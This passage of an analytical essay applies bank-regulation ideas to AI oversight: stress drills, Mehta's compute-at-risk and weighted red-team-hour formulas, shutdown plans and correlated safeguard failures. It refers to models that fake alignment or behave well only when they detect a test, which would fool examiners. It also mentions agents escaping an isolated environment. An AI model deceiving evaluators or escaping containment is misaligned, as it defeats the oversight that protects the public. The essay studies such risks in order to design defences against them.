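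Most current AI tests check whether a model will do something harmful. A closer equivalent of a bank stress test would assume that it does and measure whether the company copes. Mehta proposes exercises that simulate events such as an insider stealing data from a company's AI agent or somebody tampering with the training process. Examiners would time how long staff take to recognise the problem and how long the intruder remains in the system. A drill before the Hugging Face attack might have revealed that OpenAI's staff would let a test continue after an alert.

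In a bank stress test, the Federal Reserve can add up losses from thousands of different loans because they are all measured in dollars, and it can tell a bank how much more capital it needs. Nobody can combine a failed shutdown drill and a harmful chemistry answer into one figure in the same way. The results of an AI stress test would also go out of date when the developer changed the model.

### Mehta's safety buffers

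A capital requirement is useful partly because it makes failures easier to survive without regulators having to predict them. A bank can absorb losses up to the amount of its capital, whether they come from bad mortgages, fraud or something no regulator has thought of.

Mehta adapts this idea to models that companies use internally. Banks with riskier assets need more capital, and under Mehta's scheme, companies with riskier models would need more testing and tighter controls. Three measurements would determine how much. The first estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

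compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach scores range from 0 to 1. A model scores 1 for autonomy if it can act as freely as the most autonomous system in the industry, and 1 for reach if it can affect as many people and other systems as the most widely deployed one.

The second counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, which is called red-teaming. An hour counts for less if the testers work for the developer or can see little of the model:

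weighted red-team hours = sum of (hours × independence × access)

The third is a robustness score, also from 0 to 1. It measures how consistently the model behaves safely when testers try to trick it or give it long, unfamiliar tasks.

Mehta works through an invented example in which about 400 researchers inside a large AI company use a model with many tools. The model can write to the system that prepares code for the company's products.

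| | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (calculations) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ |
| Autonomy | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Reach | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Compute-at-risk | 3.15 × 10²⁵ | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The top risk tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵. The company has disclosed only some of what the model can do, so the regulator uses the cautious estimate, which puts the model in the top tier. The company could avoid that tier by disclosing enough to justify the lower figures, so it has a reason to disclose more.

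The model's testing record looks good until the weights are applied.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| A hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| A government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A top-tier model needs 1,000 weighted hours, so this one is 412 short. The company's own team would need another 1,373 hours to make up the difference. The government institute would need 1,030 hours with its present access, but only 412 with full access. This gives the company a strong reason to give independent testers more access.

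The robustness score is 0.62, below the required 0.75. The company would therefore have to restrict the model's network access, stop it from writing to the product code until an independent audit, and give it no new users or tools. It would also have to pay for more independent evaluation. Mehta chose all the thresholds for illustration, and only trials with real companies could show whether they are sensible.

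Requirements could also rise when the whole industry speeds up. Bank regulators can raise capital requirements when lending grows unusually fast compared with the economy. Mehta's equivalent is a capability surge index, based on how quickly total compute-at-risk is growing at the most important companies. The index also includes progress on standard tests and whether models have passed preset danger thresholds. A high reading would oblige the regulator to explain publicly how it would respond, but wouldn't raise requirements automatically.

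The index would pick up growth in computing power, but it could miss much of a surge in autonomy unless the other tests caught it, because it measures autonomy relative to the most autonomous system in the industry. Suppose that system becomes twice as autonomous and the model in the example stays the same. The leading system still scores 1, while the example model's compute-at-risk halves because the best estimate of its autonomy falls from 0.70 to 0.35. Measuring autonomy against a fixed standard would avoid this problem.

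Mehta regards gaming as the most important structural weakness. If the company in the example persuaded the regulator to lower its cautious autonomy score from 0.85 to 0.65, the model would drop out of the top tier. Mehta therefore proposes that trained evaluators use a standard scoring table as a floor, much like the floor under banks' own risk models. Companies would publish both their own scores and the standard ones, and outside auditors could penalise false reports. Developers might also game the robustness tests by training a model to do well on them without making it safer elsewhere.

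Mehta also lists some dangers of regulation in general. Large companies could influence the rules or be the only ones able to afford to comply, and developers could move work abroad, hide it, or rush to reach a milestone before the rules tighten. Mehta also warns that a government could use the system to spy on AI companies or punish those out of political favour, which seems plausible after the government's order against Anthropic in June.

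The scheme also assumes that companies cooperate, and no US agency can currently force them to report the information the scheme needs. Mehta concedes that the numbers are estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance by looking as rigorous as bank ratios.

The main weakness of substituting red-team hours for capital is that they don't absorb losses. If an AI system fails after 1,000 hours of testing, the testing does nothing for the people it harms. The controls on autonomy and reach are closer to capital, because a model that can't spend money or contact outside systems can do less damage whatever goes wrong with it. These controls would be the best part of the scheme to adopt first.

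### Living wills and shutdown plans

Large banks must also write living wills, which explain how the authorities could wind them up without severely damaging the financial system. US regulators can reject a plan, and in 2016 they judged the plans of five of the eight largest banks not credible. Mehta's version for AI is a plan for interrupting or retiring a dangerous model. Writing one would force a company to find out which customers and systems depend on the model before the company had to switch it off.

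This could make a shutdown much easier to order. In the earlier example, a shutdown that did half as much harm as the failure was worthwhile only if the chance of failure was above 50%. If a good plan cuts the shutdown's harm to a tenth of the failure's, the shutdown is worthwhile once that chance is above 10%.

Officials might still ignore the plan. Credit Suisse had one when it collapsed in 2023, but the Swiss authorities arranged a rushed takeover by its rival UBS instead. An AI company should therefore practise its plan by switching the model off for a few hours, a kind of trial that a bank can't run for its own bankruptcy.

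### Preparing before the crisis

Paech and Cohen's working paper for the OECD, *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, looks for wider lessons in eighteen case studies from the 2008 crisis and digital finance. It identifies six recurring difficulties: regulators know less than firms, fail to see system-wide risks, adapt slowly, act after bad practices have become entrenched, struggle to make rules effective, and coordinate poorly across borders.

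Paech concludes from the paper that regulators should be able to act on a risk before it causes harm, and that rules should cover activities that carry the same risk, whatever firms call them. Applied to AI, the second lesson would put a powerful model used only inside a company under much the same rules as a released one.

Paech also contrasts the improvised response to Lehman's failure with the more orderly handling of Silicon Valley Bank, where officials used procedures prepared in advance. The contrast is fair, though officials still had to decide over a weekend to protect the bank's uninsured depositors. Common rules will be harder to negotiate for digital technology than for finance, because governments disagree about what they want from the technology, while financial regulators could at least agree that they wanted stability.

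Paech and Cohen conclude that governments will have to spend as much on digital regulation as they did on financial reform. AI oversight currently falls far short of that. METR has six people inside Anthropic, while FINRA spends $1.3 billion a year supervising stockbrokers.

### Safeguards that fail together

Using several safeguards at once helps only if they don't all fail in the same circumstances. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates this with ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten safeguards fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always fail together, they all fail 10% of the time, the same as one safeguard alone.

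Investors made a similar mistake before 2008. They thought mortgages from different parts of the country were unlikely to default together, but a national fall in house prices affected them all. Even a partly shared weakness can make joint failure much more likely. Suppose three safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and half of each one's failures come from the same shared cause. All three then fail together about 5% of the time, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. Adding more safeguards with the same weakness cannot bring the rate below 5%.

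Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in ability or a model that pretends to be aligned. Three relatively cheap techniques, which train a model on feedback from people, from another AI or from a weaker supervisor, are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. A better combination would be debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and editing the model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Under each of six conditions, at least one of these two techniques should still work. Neither protects against the seventh, in which a model learns the wrong lesson from its alignment training and behaves dangerously in new situations.

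These judgements come from reasoning about how the techniques work, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They also leave out monitoring and safety testing, but the same question applies to the safeguards borrowed from finance. A model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could pass a stress test, earn a high robustness score and mislead examiners who rely on those results. A self-regulatory organisation would probably base its decisions on the same evidence. Limits on what the model can access are less vulnerable to this because they don't depend on how it behaves in a test. They can still fail in other ways, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment.

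The safeguards also differ in how much has to go wrong before they become useful. The ranking below starts with the one that depends least on an earlier failure.

| Rank | Safeguard | What it needs first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limits on autonomy and reach | No failure, and no correct guess about what might fail |
| 2 | Examiners inside the company | A warning sign that somebody can see |
| 3 | Stress tests and drills | Somebody to think of the scenario, often because something like it has already happened |
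| 4 | Shutdown plans | A failure that has begun but that people can still stop |
| 5 | A self-regulatory organisation | Usually a failure that persuades its members to change the rules |

Examiners come above stress tests because they can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, such as an unauthorised message board. A self-regulatory organisation comes last. It could write rules before anything goes wrong, but FINRA created its whistleblower office only after Bernie Madoff's fraud, and the SEC demanded more public members on governing boards after a price-fixing scandal in 1994. Such a body would still be valuable because it could make the other four safeguards compulsory.

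Companies have made the most progress with examiners, which cost them little and don't stop them from using their models. The limits at the top of the ranking would cost them much more, because a model is most profitable when it can do a lot without supervision. Competition will therefore push companies to loosen those limits first.
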